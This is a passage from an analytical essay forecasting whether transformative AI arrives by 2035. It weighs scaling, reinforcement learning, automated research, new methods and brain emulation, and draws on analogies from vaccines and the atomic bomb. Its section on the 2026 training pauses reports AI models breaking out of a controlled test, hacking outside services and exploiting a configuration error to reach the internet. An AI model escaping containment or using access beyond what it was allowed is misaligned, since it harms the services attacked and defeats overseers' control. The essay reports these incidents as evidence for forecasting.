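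If software progresses tenfold a year, which is Epoch's best guess, the return to research rises from 1 to about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, below the estimated 9% that each point added. But the 9% is probably much too high. Cunningham and colleagues themselves consider the fourfold figure behind it very likely an overestimate, and *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, cites METR's own research on how badly calibrated answers to such surveys can be. If research has sped up less than twofold over those 16 points, each point added less than 4.5%, which is too little even for the lower threshold.

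On this evidence, the loop probably wasn't self-sustaining in mid-2026. But the evidence is averaged over a year and a half, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and do not rule out an acceleration soon.

Bottlenecks could stop the effect from growing further. Automated researchers need chips for their experiments, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature survey which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Some parts of the work may also improve much faster than others. If training consists of two equally expensive processes and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls by half but no further until somebody improves the other.

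An acceleration might also leave out abilities that the economy needs. AI systems could keep getting better at optimising code, which is easy to measure, while improving slowly at everything else. Automated research that starts in the next few years could then fail to produce TAI by 2035, although Qureshi writes in *Pathways to short TAI timelines* that such a failure is hard to argue for.

Conversely, automated research could contribute to TAI without ever becoming self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the feedback from AI improving AI to the spread of a disease, with a reproduction number that must exceed 1 for improvements to compound. AI can progress rapidly with the number below 1 if something else, such as investment, keeps driving progress. For example, a laboratory that works twice as fast for the nine years to 2035 gets eighteen years of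 research done, as long as its experiments speed up too.

### A new learning method

Language models may lack something that no amount of training will supply. The best-known advocate of this view is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years. He left at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, which is building world models. A world model predicts what will happen next in an environment, including the results of different actions, so that a system can plan by comparing those results.

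LeCun argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. The child can clear a table, which the language model can't do. One reply is that people blind from birth grow up just as intelligent with far less sensory data, so the quantity of visual information can't be what matters most. Acting in the world may still matter, since blind children do that too.

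He also argues that mistakes accumulate when a system produces one word at a time. If each word has a 0.1% chance of sending the answer irretrievably wrong, a 1,000-word answer stays on track only 37% of the time. The arithmetic is right, but errors clearly aren't as irretrievable as the argument assumes, since reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back. In March 2024 the best Claude model could complete programming tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, a newer one could handle tasks of about twelve hours, according to outside tests reported by Anthropic.

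World models have produced some impressive demonstrations. LeCun's former group at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 (2025) on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move unfamiliar objects in laboratories that were new to it, and succeeded about 65% to 80% of the time. Google DeepMind's Dreamer learned to find diamonds in the game *Minecraft* without human examples, by practising on events that its own world model predicted. Language models were slow to acquire these abilities, but neither system can do anything like the range of intellectual work that language models do.

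Another proposed ingredient is continual learning. After training, a language model's weights normally stay fixed, so it can't build up experience in a job as an employee does. It can keep notes and reread them, which helps but isn't the same as becoming more skilled. If developers simply continue training it on new material, it tends to lose some of what it knew. In late 2025, Google researchers proposed a remedy called nested learning, in which different parts of a network update at different speeds. Their test models had around a billion weights, far fewer than the leading systems, so it is unclear whether the method would help at full size.

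Time limits this route more than the shortage of ideas does. Researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, OpenAI used it for GPT-3 three years later, and GPT-4 followed in 2023. A method that took the same six years to mature would have to appear by about 2029 to be ready by 2035. Larger budgets and automated research could shorten the delay, and the method may already exist in a paper that few people have read. But most promising ideas in AI never replace existing methods, and a world model's success in a robot laboratory isn't yet enough to show that it will.

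### Brain emulation

The brain is the only system known to produce general intelligence, so copying it avoids the question of which learning method would work. Researchers cut it into very thin slices, photograph them with electron microscopes and trace every connection between neurons.

Brain scanning has made progress. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Another team used the map to build a simple simulation that correctly predicted several of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections, together with recordings of many of the neurons' activity.

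A mouse brain is about 500 times larger than that sample, which took a large team most of a decade. A human brain has more than 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. When researchers at Harvard and Google scanned a cubic millimetre of human cortex, the images filled 1,400 terabytes. At that resolution, images of a whole human brain would fill more than a billion terabytes.

A map of the connections also leaves out much of what a simulation needs, such as how strong each connection is and how it changes with experience. For example, biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but there is still no generally accepted simulation that behaves like the living worm. Shah uses this example against Neuromorph. Late in 2025, scientists simulated a mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. But they assembled it from data on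 many animals, so it wasn't a copy of any particular mouse's cortex and didn't have a mouse's memories or skills.

Emulating a human brain by 2035 therefore looks very unlikely. Copying only how the brain learns is more plausible, since an engineer might need just one small circuit and the rules that change its connections. But mapping the complete wiring of a fly's brain has not led to any major advance in AI. If the approach did work, it would produce a new learning method that runs on ordinary chips, so it would make sense to count it as a new learning method rather than as brain emulation.

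### What AI researchers expect to work

Surveys usually ask researchers when advanced AI will arrive and seldom ask how. The *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, a report by the main American association of AI scientists, includes a survey that did. About 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Respondents largely rejected relying on training compute alone, but their answers are limited evidence about 2035. About two thirds of them worked in universities, where few people can train the largest models. The report came out in March 2025, when reasoning models were six months old, and respondents may have disagreed about whether those counted as a current approach. TAI is also a broader target than AGI. A respondent who rejected scaling could still expect a new method within five years, or within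 fifty. The survey didn't collect probabilities for each alternative, which a forecaster would need to add up the routes.

### Three routes or one?

Training compute, reinforcement learning and automated research all improve the same models. Cunningham and colleagues represent them as parts of one system. In their system, capabilities depend on software efficiency, training compute and data. Software efficiency in turn depends on people, AI systems and experiments, and economic feedback increases every input.

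The uses also compete for chips, because a chip running automated researchers isn't available to train the next model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments.

Whether these routes are separate depends on how well one input can replace another. Suppose capability equals software efficiency multiplied by training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Automated research that raises efficiency to 1,000 brings capability to 100,000 with no additional chips, so it is a route of its own. Now suppose efficiency counts only up to the amount of training compute. Capability then stays at 10,000 however good the software gets, until the developer buys more chips, so automated research is a way to use chips better rather than a separate route.

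The Transformer comparison suggests that the truth is between the two. But researchers may have found methods that work best with enormous amounts of compute because they expected to have it. If chips became scarce, they would look for methods that need less compute, and might find some. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the historical pattern can support arguments for or against a software-driven acceleration, depending on the rest of the model.

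Some people go further and argue that any approach that works will probably be a variant of one basic recipe for general intelligence. They point out that the past decade's best systems used fairly similar networks and improved mainly through data and compute. On this view, there seem to be many routes to TAI only because nobody knows the recipe yet.

That may be true without making TAI less likely. If exactly one of five different keys opens a door, someone holding all five is certain to get in, even though only one key could have worked, while someone holding one key picked at random has a 20% chance. The extra keys would fail to improve the odds only if all five were copies. The forecast therefore depends on whether the attempts can fail for different reasons, not on whether the successful systems would resemble each other.

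Human learning is some evidence that more than one recipe exists. A child learns to speak from perhaps a hundred million words, while large language models learn from trillions. Either brains use a different method, or evolution did the equivalent of much of the training in advance. People who believe in a single recipe can accept the second explanation, so the comparison doesn't settle the dispute.

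For a forecast to 2035, it seems best to treat training compute, reinforcement learning and automated research as one programme with several inputs. A shortage of good text hurts ordinary training more than reinforcement learning, but a shortage of chips or tight restrictions on building data centres would hurt all three. Local opposition is already having an effect. Cunningham and colleagues note that at least 20 American data-centre projects fell through in the first three months of 2026. A new learning method is more independent of the other routes because it could succeed even if language models can't produce transformative AI, though its developers would probably still need many of the same chips to show that it works.

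| Route | Chips and electricity | Data | New ideas | Money and permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More training compute | More every year, for ever larger training runs | Large amounts of good text, video or synthetic data | Few, if current methods keep working | Fast-growing investment, and permission to build data centres and train |
| Reinforcement learning and longer thinking | A lot for training, and more each time someone uses the model | Problems with answers that a computer can check | Ways to learn from tasks that are hard to check | Much the same as for training compute |
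| Automated AI research | A lot for experiments and for running the AI researchers | Reliable measures of whether research has succeeded | Better judgement about what to study, from models or people | Much the same, plus permission to let AI systems do the research |
| A new learning method | Unknown, but probably a lot to prove it at full size | Possibly video, robot recordings or experience on the job | At least one major advance, by about 2029 | Patient investors at first, then much the same as for training compute |
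| Brain emulation | A lot for processing scans and running simulations | Complete brain scans, and measurements of how connections change | Several advances in microscopy and neuroscience | Long-term research funding, and approval for work on brain tissue |

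## If the leading route stalls, would the others still arrive in time?

Suppose that around 2030 training bigger models stops producing much better ones, and TAI hasn't arrived. The other routes then have about five years left. By the chain rule, how much they add to the forecast depends on their chance of succeeding in that situation, which depends on what caused the stall.

A shortage of text would probably do the least damage to the other routes. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. But AI agents doing AI research can change a training program, run it and measure the result, so they get much of their feedback without new text. Shortages of chips, memory, electricity or money would probably do more damage, because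 automated research needs them as much as ordinary training does.

### When computing power runs short

Automated research needs computing power both to run the AI researchers and to test their ideas, and the amount used to run them is growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute spent on running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

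A memory shortage would particularly restrict this use. A running model takes up fast memory beside the processor, and each task takes up more, so a company could have idle processors and still be unable to run more AI researchers. Electricity limits everything in a data centre. Power shortages had already hindered some training runs by late 2024, according to *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (2024), a Reuters story published by IOL.

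Developers would keep their existing chips in a shortage. If sales of computing power rose 2.5-fold a year until 2030 and then stayed at that year's level, the world would have about four times as much computing power in 2035 as in 2030, or three times as much if owners had scrapped all the chips they had in 2030. With continued growth, it would have almost 100 times as much.

Automated researchers would then have to make up for the missing compute with better ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure whether they could, using the elasticity of substitution (σ), which is how readily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough research labour can make up for a lack of compute. If it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits the pace of progress.

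A common formula for combining the two, giving them equal weight, is

research effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose AI gives a company 100 times as much research labour and its compute stays the same. The result depends enormously on σ:

| Elasticity (σ) | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 35-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | about 2-fold |
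| 0 | none |

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Their simpler model gives an estimate of 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are good substitutes.

Their other model accounts for the possibility that an idea that works in a small AI model may fail in a large one. Research then needs experiments near the size of the largest AI models, and these have risen in cost faster than wages. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

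Neither figure is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Using the wrong ratio would not distort the estimates if the true one had stayed constant. But the assumption also fixes the number of large experiments a company could run, one of the two inputs in their second model. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on things other than final training runs implies a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. The definitions may differ, but the gap shows how little outsiders know about how these companies use their chips.

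A year later the dispute was still open. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on a compute bottleneck mixed, because small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour and leaves bottlenecks in experimental compute to future research. As an inexpensive way to learn more, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

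The two answers lead to very different forecasts for 2035. If compute limits research completely and research effort stays at its 2030 level, software will improve more slowly each year, because new ideas get harder to find. Five years at that level would raise cumulative research effort about 6.5-fold. When effort was growing about threefold a year, the same increase took only 1.7 years, so the five years would bring about 1.7 years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. If developers' computing power still grew fourfold by 2035, they would get about 2.5 years' worth. Both amounts are less than required by Qureshi's New Spark scenario, in which automated research keeps up the current pace.

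Now suppose labour can replace compute. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return to research, all above the break-even value of 1. If the return stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take five weeks, which would leave ample time before 2035.

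The answer could also change over time. Automated researchers might begin with efficiency gains that need few experiments, then run out of such gains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, which can at most double in speed however clever the programmer is.

### When the learning method is at fault

Scaling could also stall because today's methods can't learn something that TAI requires, however many chips they run on. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argues that automated research would have the same limit. Larger models and better data improve almost everything a model does, but he argues that how fast both improve depends on people. Reinforcement learning can go far beyond human ability, but only on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

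AI research is partly such a task. Automated researchers could therefore become superhumanly fast at improving models with existing methods. Models would then reach the limit of those methods sooner, but the limit would stay the same. On this view, automated research can reach only what the current approach could have reached anyway.

Ruthenis thinks AI's results in mathematics so far, including the one OpenAI claimed in September on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, are long, difficult constructions from known pieces that contain no new concepts. He takes this as a sign that models might stay poor at the kind of original work that a new approach to AI would need.

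He is asking about runaway progress in every field, which is a much stricter endpoint than TAI. He thinks existing technology may already be on the scale of the industrial revolution, which by the definition used here would make it TAI, or close to it. So someone could accept his whole argument and still expect TAI by 2035.

His argument is also more about what current methods can reach than when they would reach it. If they would produce TAI in 2045 with human researchers, automated research might bring that date forward to 2035 without any new concepts. The argument rules out this route only if the stall in 2030 marks a permanent limit, and for several years a permanent limit could look much like a slow stretch to researchers at the time.

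Automated researchers might still find a new approach. Ruthenis accepts that this would change his conclusion, but doubts that they are suited to finding one. Others doubt that there is a sharp line between a new concept and a long series of small improvements. Thousands of minor gains in how efficiently models learn could add up to what people would call a new method. Models can also grade work that no simple program can check, which may extend reinforcement learning well beyond mathematics and code.

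Evidence on whether AI can do original research is limited. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. They also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with people's, and another that found weaknesses in the choice of ideas and their execution.

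A more direct test would be to train a large model on text with all general relativity removed, give it a textbook on the subject, and then give it the work of a graduate research assistant. Students regularly learn to do such work. The experiment would be expensive, since most existing models were trained on text about relativity and a new one would have to be trained without it, but a success would weaken Ruthenis's case considerably.

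If he is right about the limit, a stall of this kind leaves only the routes that don't depend on language models. Those routes could still use the chips, so a new learning method would be better off than in a stall caused by a shortage.

### The pauses of 2026

A stall could also be deliberate. Governments might restrict training, or developers might stop because they can't control their models. Something like the latter happened on a small scale in 2026.

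Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Containers are isolated environments for running software, and many different projects depended on that one service.

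OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused runs of its frontier models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored work project by project. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. Many projects involving its next model, Astra, had to wait for more secure systems, and safety research moved to those systems first.

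Fortune reports that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it too had paused some of its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its systems, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as restarting reinforcement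 learning and "internal inference of our frontier models" at the same time. Automated research happens through internal inference, which means running the models inside the company, so the same decision stopped and restarted two of the routes.

The two pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, add up to 25 days, less than 1% of the nine years to 2035. The new safeguards also have a continuing effect, because monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute that OpenAI monitors. Even if that increase applied to all of a developer's computing, a company whose computing power grows 2.5-fold a year would make up the difference in about ten weeks. The pauses and the monitoring together would then cause a delay of about three months.

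Interruptions matter more as evidence of how the routes are connected. A forecaster who had treated reinforcement learning and automated research as independent would have expected one to continue when the other was interrupted.

The two pauses were also close together, and OpenAI spent about a third of the time between 20 July and 1 October paused. At that rate, it would lose about three years by 2035, although its rivals might not. TAI arrives when the first developer succeeds, so a pause at one company can stop several routes there without changing the date much.

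A government could stop every company in a country at once, but the effect on the routes would depend on the rule. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Such a limit would hold back every route, however the developer achieved the increase. They also suggest preparing to pause particular AI research projects in data centres, which could stop automated research without affecting ordinary training. A broad three-year halt starting in 2030 would leave two of the five remaining years.

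### Where the money and chips would go

If scaling stalled, developers would turn to other methods. In late 2024, IOL reported that leading laboratories were struggling to train a model that outperformed GPT-4, then nearly two years old. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a new company, said that the results of scaling up pre-training (the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text) had plateaued. Laboratories put more effort into letting models think for longer. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds during a hand had improved it as much as making it 100,000 times bigger and training it 100,000 times longer.

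Capabilities have improved faster since the reasoning models appeared than they did before. This is probably the best real example of one route making up for trouble in another, and it happened within months.

The switch happened that quickly because the alternative was ready. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, two months before the story appeared. The new method also ran on the same kind of chips, and companies were still buying more of them every year. A stall in 2030 might come when no replacement is nearly finished, or it might be caused by a shortage that also affects the replacement.

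If larger training runs stopped being worth their cost, developers could use the chips for something else, but the immediate gain might be modest. If final training runs still take only about a tenth of research compute, cancelling all of them would give experiments only about 11% more. Developers would save more by not paying for the future runs they had planned.

It is uncertain whether the other routes would keep their funding if the leading one stalled. Cunningham and colleagues point out that most of the money for AI development comes from investors who expect future returns, rather than from current revenue. Investors who had paid for scaling might move their money to a new method, or decide they had been wrong about AI and withdraw it. Revenue could replace some of the lost investment, since AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year. But in a survey of more than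 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Customers like these could easily cut back if models stopped improving.

Recursive improvement might also remove the bottleneck that stopped scaling, as Qureshi argues. There are early examples of recursive improvement on a very small scale. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1%.

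How much this helps by 2035 depends on the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues note that developers can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while a better chip or power station takes years to manufacture or build. Software has delays too, because a large training run can take three months or more, which leaves room for at most about 20 in sequence over five years. Companies can shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, though nobody knows how far that can go.

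### Soon and eventually

If the leading route stalls, researchers might rush to work on alternatives and still not reach TAI for another decade. New methods have a lead time, the years between the start of serious work and a system that succeeds. If researchers start on a method in 2030 and it needs eight years, it arrives in 2038. That method may be a good reason to expect TAI eventually, but it doesn't raise the probability of TAI by 2035.

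Eight years is only an estimate of the lead time. Suppose the lead time is equally likely to be anything from 4 to 12 years. The chance that it is five years or less is then one in eight, so a method with a 40% chance of eventually working has a 5% chance of working by 2035. A forecaster who used the 40% figure for 2035 would overstate the method's chance by a factor of eight.

The difference grows when there are several routes. Suppose that after the stall four remain, each with an independent 40% chance of ever succeeding, and give them these illustrative dates:

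| Route | Arrival, if it succeeds | Chance that at least one has succeeded by then |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, already under way | 2033 | 40% |
| A new method that researchers start on in 2030 | 2038 | 64% |
| Another new method, which they start on in 2034 | 2042 | 78% |
| Brain emulation | 2055 | 87% |

The last three routes raise the chance of TAI by 2055 from 40% to 87%, but leave the chance by 2035 at 40%. Describing all four to an audience before asking about 2035 would encourage people to count three routes that can't affect the answer.

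Only work that has already started will help by 2035. If scaling stalled in 2030, a learning method discovered in 2026 would have had four years of development and might need only a few more. Forecasters interested in short timelines should therefore pay more attention to how many serious alternatives companies and universities are funding now than to how many they could come up with after a stall. Alternatives need money while the leading route is still doing well, but that is when it tends to be scarce.

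Shared conditions also matter less over a long period if they are temporary. Suppose that in each five-year period there is a 40% chance that researchers have enough computing power, whatever happened in the previous one. If they do, each of three routes has a 50% chance of succeeding in that period, and if they don't, none can. Over one period, the chance that at least one route succeeds is 35%, compared with 49% for three independent routes that each have the same 20% chance overall. Over fifty years, the chances are 98.7% and 99.9%. Depending on the same computing power lowers the chance of success by 14 points over five years but only about one point over fifty, because researchers can try each route again when a shortage ends.

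Delays also affect short forecasts more than long ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the possibility that more AI research effort might always take a few years to produce technological progress. Such a lag would postpone a period of very rapid progress without preventing it. It would hardly affect a forecast about this century, but a three-year lag would take up most of the time between a stall in 2030 and the end of 2035.

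## What happened to other technologies with several routes?

Researchers have pursued several routes at once to other difficult technologies, and the outcomes give some evidence of how often routes fail together. Of the four cases below, COVID-19 vaccines and the atomic bomb arrived quickly, while HIV vaccines and fusion power still haven't arrived after decades of work. These cases don't give a 50% base rate for TAI, since they are few and famous, and half were chosen because they haven't succeeded.

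### COVID-19 vaccines

By September 2020, developers were working on about 235 COVID-19 vaccines, using at least seven platforms, or types of vaccine. These included vaccines containing killed virus, a piece of viral protein, or RNA that the body's cells use to make the protein.

Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, studied how many of these candidates governments should pay for before trials had finished. The model that Ahuja and colleagues describe in their online appendix gives a candidate four ways to fail. As of August 2020, they used these probabilities of avoiding each one:

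- a property of the virus that defeats every vaccine (90%);
- a problem with the whole platform (80% for established platforms, 60% for RNA and 40% for DNA);
- a problem with the candidate's subcategory, a narrower version of the platform (80%);
- a problem with the individual candidate (50% if it was in final trials, down to 14% if nobody had yet tested it on people).

Success meant manufacturing the vaccine quickly and in quantity as well as winning approval. A candidate on an established platform in final trials therefore had a 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 28.8% chance. The chance that at least one of several such candidates succeeds depends on what they have in common:

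| What the candidates share | Two candidates | Ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Virus, platform and subcategory | 43% | 58% |
| Virus and platform | 46% | 72% |
| Virus only | 48% | 88% |
| Nothing | 49% | 97% |

The dependence between candidates hardly matters when there are two, but it makes a difference of almost 40 percentage points when there are ten. The total chance of success can't exceed 90% however many candidates there are, because they all have to work against the same virus.

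*COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues, 2020), a paper for the think tank Center for Global Development, forecast when the first COVID-19 vaccine would be approved. The researchers interviewed 16 experts and used their answers to run 30,000 simulations. Whenever a candidate succeeded or failed in a simulation, the model adjusted the chances of others on the same platform. Full or conditional approval by a strict regulator counted as success, but emergency authorisation didn't.

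| By the end of | Chance of at least one approval |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | 1.7% |
| January 2021 | 14% |
| April 2021 | 50% |
| December 2021 | 85% |
| December 2022 | 98% |

The first approval came on 21 December 2020, when the European Commission gave the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech a conditional marketing authorisation. That was about four months before the median forecast, and the model had given less than a 2% chance of an approval by then. Britain's regulator had authorised the same vaccine on 2 December (Center for Health Security, 2021), but that doesn't count because it was an emergency measure.

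The experts thought final trials would most likely take nine months, but Pfizer's took less than four. They also gave protein vaccines a better chance of getting through final trials than RNA vaccines, 65% against 47%. The first two vaccines approved in Europe both used RNA, and the first protein vaccine approved there, made by Novavax, came a year after Pfizer's. A government that had backed only protein vaccines would have waited much longer, so the first vaccine did arrive sooner because there were several routes.

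McDonnell and colleagues also assembled a portfolio of six candidates, choosing each one for its chance of success in the simulations where those already chosen had failed. The six had an 85.7% chance of producing at least one approval, compared with 86.1% if they had been fully independent, so the model treated different platforms as almost independent. Unlike Ahuja and colleagues' model, it did not include anything like a 10% chance that no vaccine would work, which helps explain why it gave only a 0.5% chance of no approval by September 2023.

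The simulations treated the experts' average estimates as correct, although the experts could easily have been wrong about all the platforms at once. With more pessimistic inputs for every platform, the risk of no vaccine rose from 0.5% to almost 20%. Someone who thought there was a one in four chance that the pessimists were right should therefore have put the risk at about 5%, ten times the main forecast.

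Vaccine development went better than either model suggested. By January 2021, only one candidate with substantial funding had definitely failed, a University of Queensland vaccine that caused false positives on HIV tests. Ahuja and colleagues wondered whether the good results were luck, or whether they had underestimated either the chance of success or the correlation between candidates. Higher correlation could explain the results because candidates that tend to fail together also tend to succeed together. One pandemic isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

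### HIV vaccines

In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, said she hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than four decades later, no regulator has licensed one.

It was not for lack of different approaches. Developers began in the 1980s by copying the successful hepatitis B vaccine, which uses a protein from the outside of the virus, according to Interia GeekWeek's *Prace nad szczepionką na HIV przyspieszają. Niemcy odkryli potężne przeciwciało*. That failed because HIV mutates so fast. Hindustan Times' *Train the cell, then deploy* lists the large trials that came later:

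| Trial | Result |
|---|---|
| STEP | Stopped in 2007, after signs that the vaccine raised the risk of infection in some men |
| RV144, in Thailand | Reduced infections by 31%, reported in 2009 |
| HVTN 702, in South Africa | No protection from a redesigned version of the Thai vaccine |
| Imbokodo | Stopped in 2021 for lack of effect |
| Mosaico | Stopped in 2023 for lack of effect |

RV144, which took place in Thailand, is still the only trial of an HIV vaccine to find a statistically significant benefit, according to aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026). The vaccine tested in South Africa was nearly the same as the Thai one but contained a different adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. It produced a stronger response than the Thai vaccine, but apparently a less useful one.

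Most of these failures are due to features of the virus that any vaccine has to deal with, whatever its platform. HIV is covered in sugar molecules that also coat human cells, so the immune system has trouble recognising it. It mutates so much that the viruses inside one person can differ greatly. It also changes shape after infecting a cell.

Johnson & Johnson used the same carrier, a modified cold virus called Ad26, in its failed HIV vaccine trials, Imbokodo and Mosaico, and in its COVID-19 vaccine, which regulators authorised in early 2021. The difference in outcome therefore seems to have come mostly from the disease each vaccine targeted.

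McDonnell and colleagues' experts had recognised this before any COVID-19 vaccine succeeded. On a scale from 1 (easiest) to 10 (hardest), they rated COVID-19 3.5 on average as a vaccine target, and most thought it would be much easier than HIV. The COVID-19 virus mutated relatively slowly, and people who caught it seemed to become immune, at least for a while. By contrast, the immune system almost never clears HIV. A forecaster in 2020 could therefore have learned more from how patients recovered than from the number of vaccine platforms.

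The human brain proves that general intelligence is possible. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it, so its existence is little evidence about whether engineers can match it by 2035.

Researchers have recently tried to get around the immune system's difficulties by injecting people with antibodies instead of prompting their bodies to make them. CAPRISA (2026), a South African research centre, gave 512 young women two antibodies that each block many strains of HIV, and gave 511 others a placebo. In the first group 22 women became infected, compared with 17 in the second, so the antibodies gave no overall protection. Of the 39 viruses, 25 were resistant to both antibodies and 12 to one of them.

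The two antibodies could have failed together this often without any link between their failures, because each was weak. On average, about four in five of the viruses were resistant to any given antibody. If the two were about equally weak and failed independently, both would fail against 63% of the viruses, close to the actual figure of 64%. But the researchers hadn't expected so much resistance. If they had learned that one antibody had failed, they would have had reason to expect less of the other, because both were facing viruses that might have changed.

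An HIV vaccine may still arrive. Hindustan Times reports that a new method, which trains immune cells in stages to make broadly effective antibodies, produced protective levels of them in a monkey for the first time. Only one monkey reached those levels, and fewer than half showed any antibody response. Mark Feinberg, who runs the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative, told Interia GeekWeek that an effective vaccine is on the horizon, but Kumwenda (2026) writes in *The State of HIV Prevention* that recent progress doesn't mean one is imminent.

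Drugs have succeeded in preventing HIV where vaccines have not. US regulators approved a daily pill in 2012, and people can now take an injection, lenacapavir, just twice a year. Kumwenda reports that no one who chose the injection in a follow-up to one of its main trials caught HIV. The drugs attack parts of the virus's machinery directly, so they don't depend on the immune system recognising it. A forecaster asked in 1984 about "a medicine that prevents infection" should have given a higher probability than one asked about "a vaccine", because the broader question included routes that avoided the main obstacle. The broad definition of TAI raises its probability in the same way.

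### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, is probably the best historical example of parallel routes meeting a deadline. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, or plutonium, which engineers had to make in a reactor. In May 1942 the scientists in charge were considering three methods for separating uranium and two kinds of reactor for making plutonium. They couldn't tell which would be fastest, and they feared that Germany was ahead, so they recommended pursuing all five.

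One separation method, the centrifuge, kept breaking down, and the project dropped it before the end of the year. Of the two remaining methods, gaseous diffusion involved pushing uranium gas through a porous barrier, and for a long time nobody could make a good enough barrier. The other, electromagnetic separation, worked, but slowly. In 1944 the project added another method, thermal diffusion, which could enrich uranium only slightly.

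In 1945 engineers used these methods one after another. Thermal diffusion enriched the uranium a little, gaseous diffusion enriched it further, and the electromagnetic plant finished the enrichment. None of the three alone would have produced enough material by that summer. They had started as alternatives but became stages of a single route, so anyone who had counted them as three separate chances of success would have been too optimistic about each one, even though the combination worked.

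The plutonium bomb is a clearer case of a backup that mattered. The first plan was a gun design, which would fire one piece of plutonium into another. In 1944 measurements showed that plutonium from reactors gave off so many stray neutrons that such a bomb would blow itself apart before most of the material could react. Los Alamos gave up on the gun design for plutonium that July and turned to implosion, which squeezes a ball of plutonium with surrounding explosives. A small group there had been studying implosion since 1943, which is largely why the laboratory could test a working device only a year later, on 16 July 1945.

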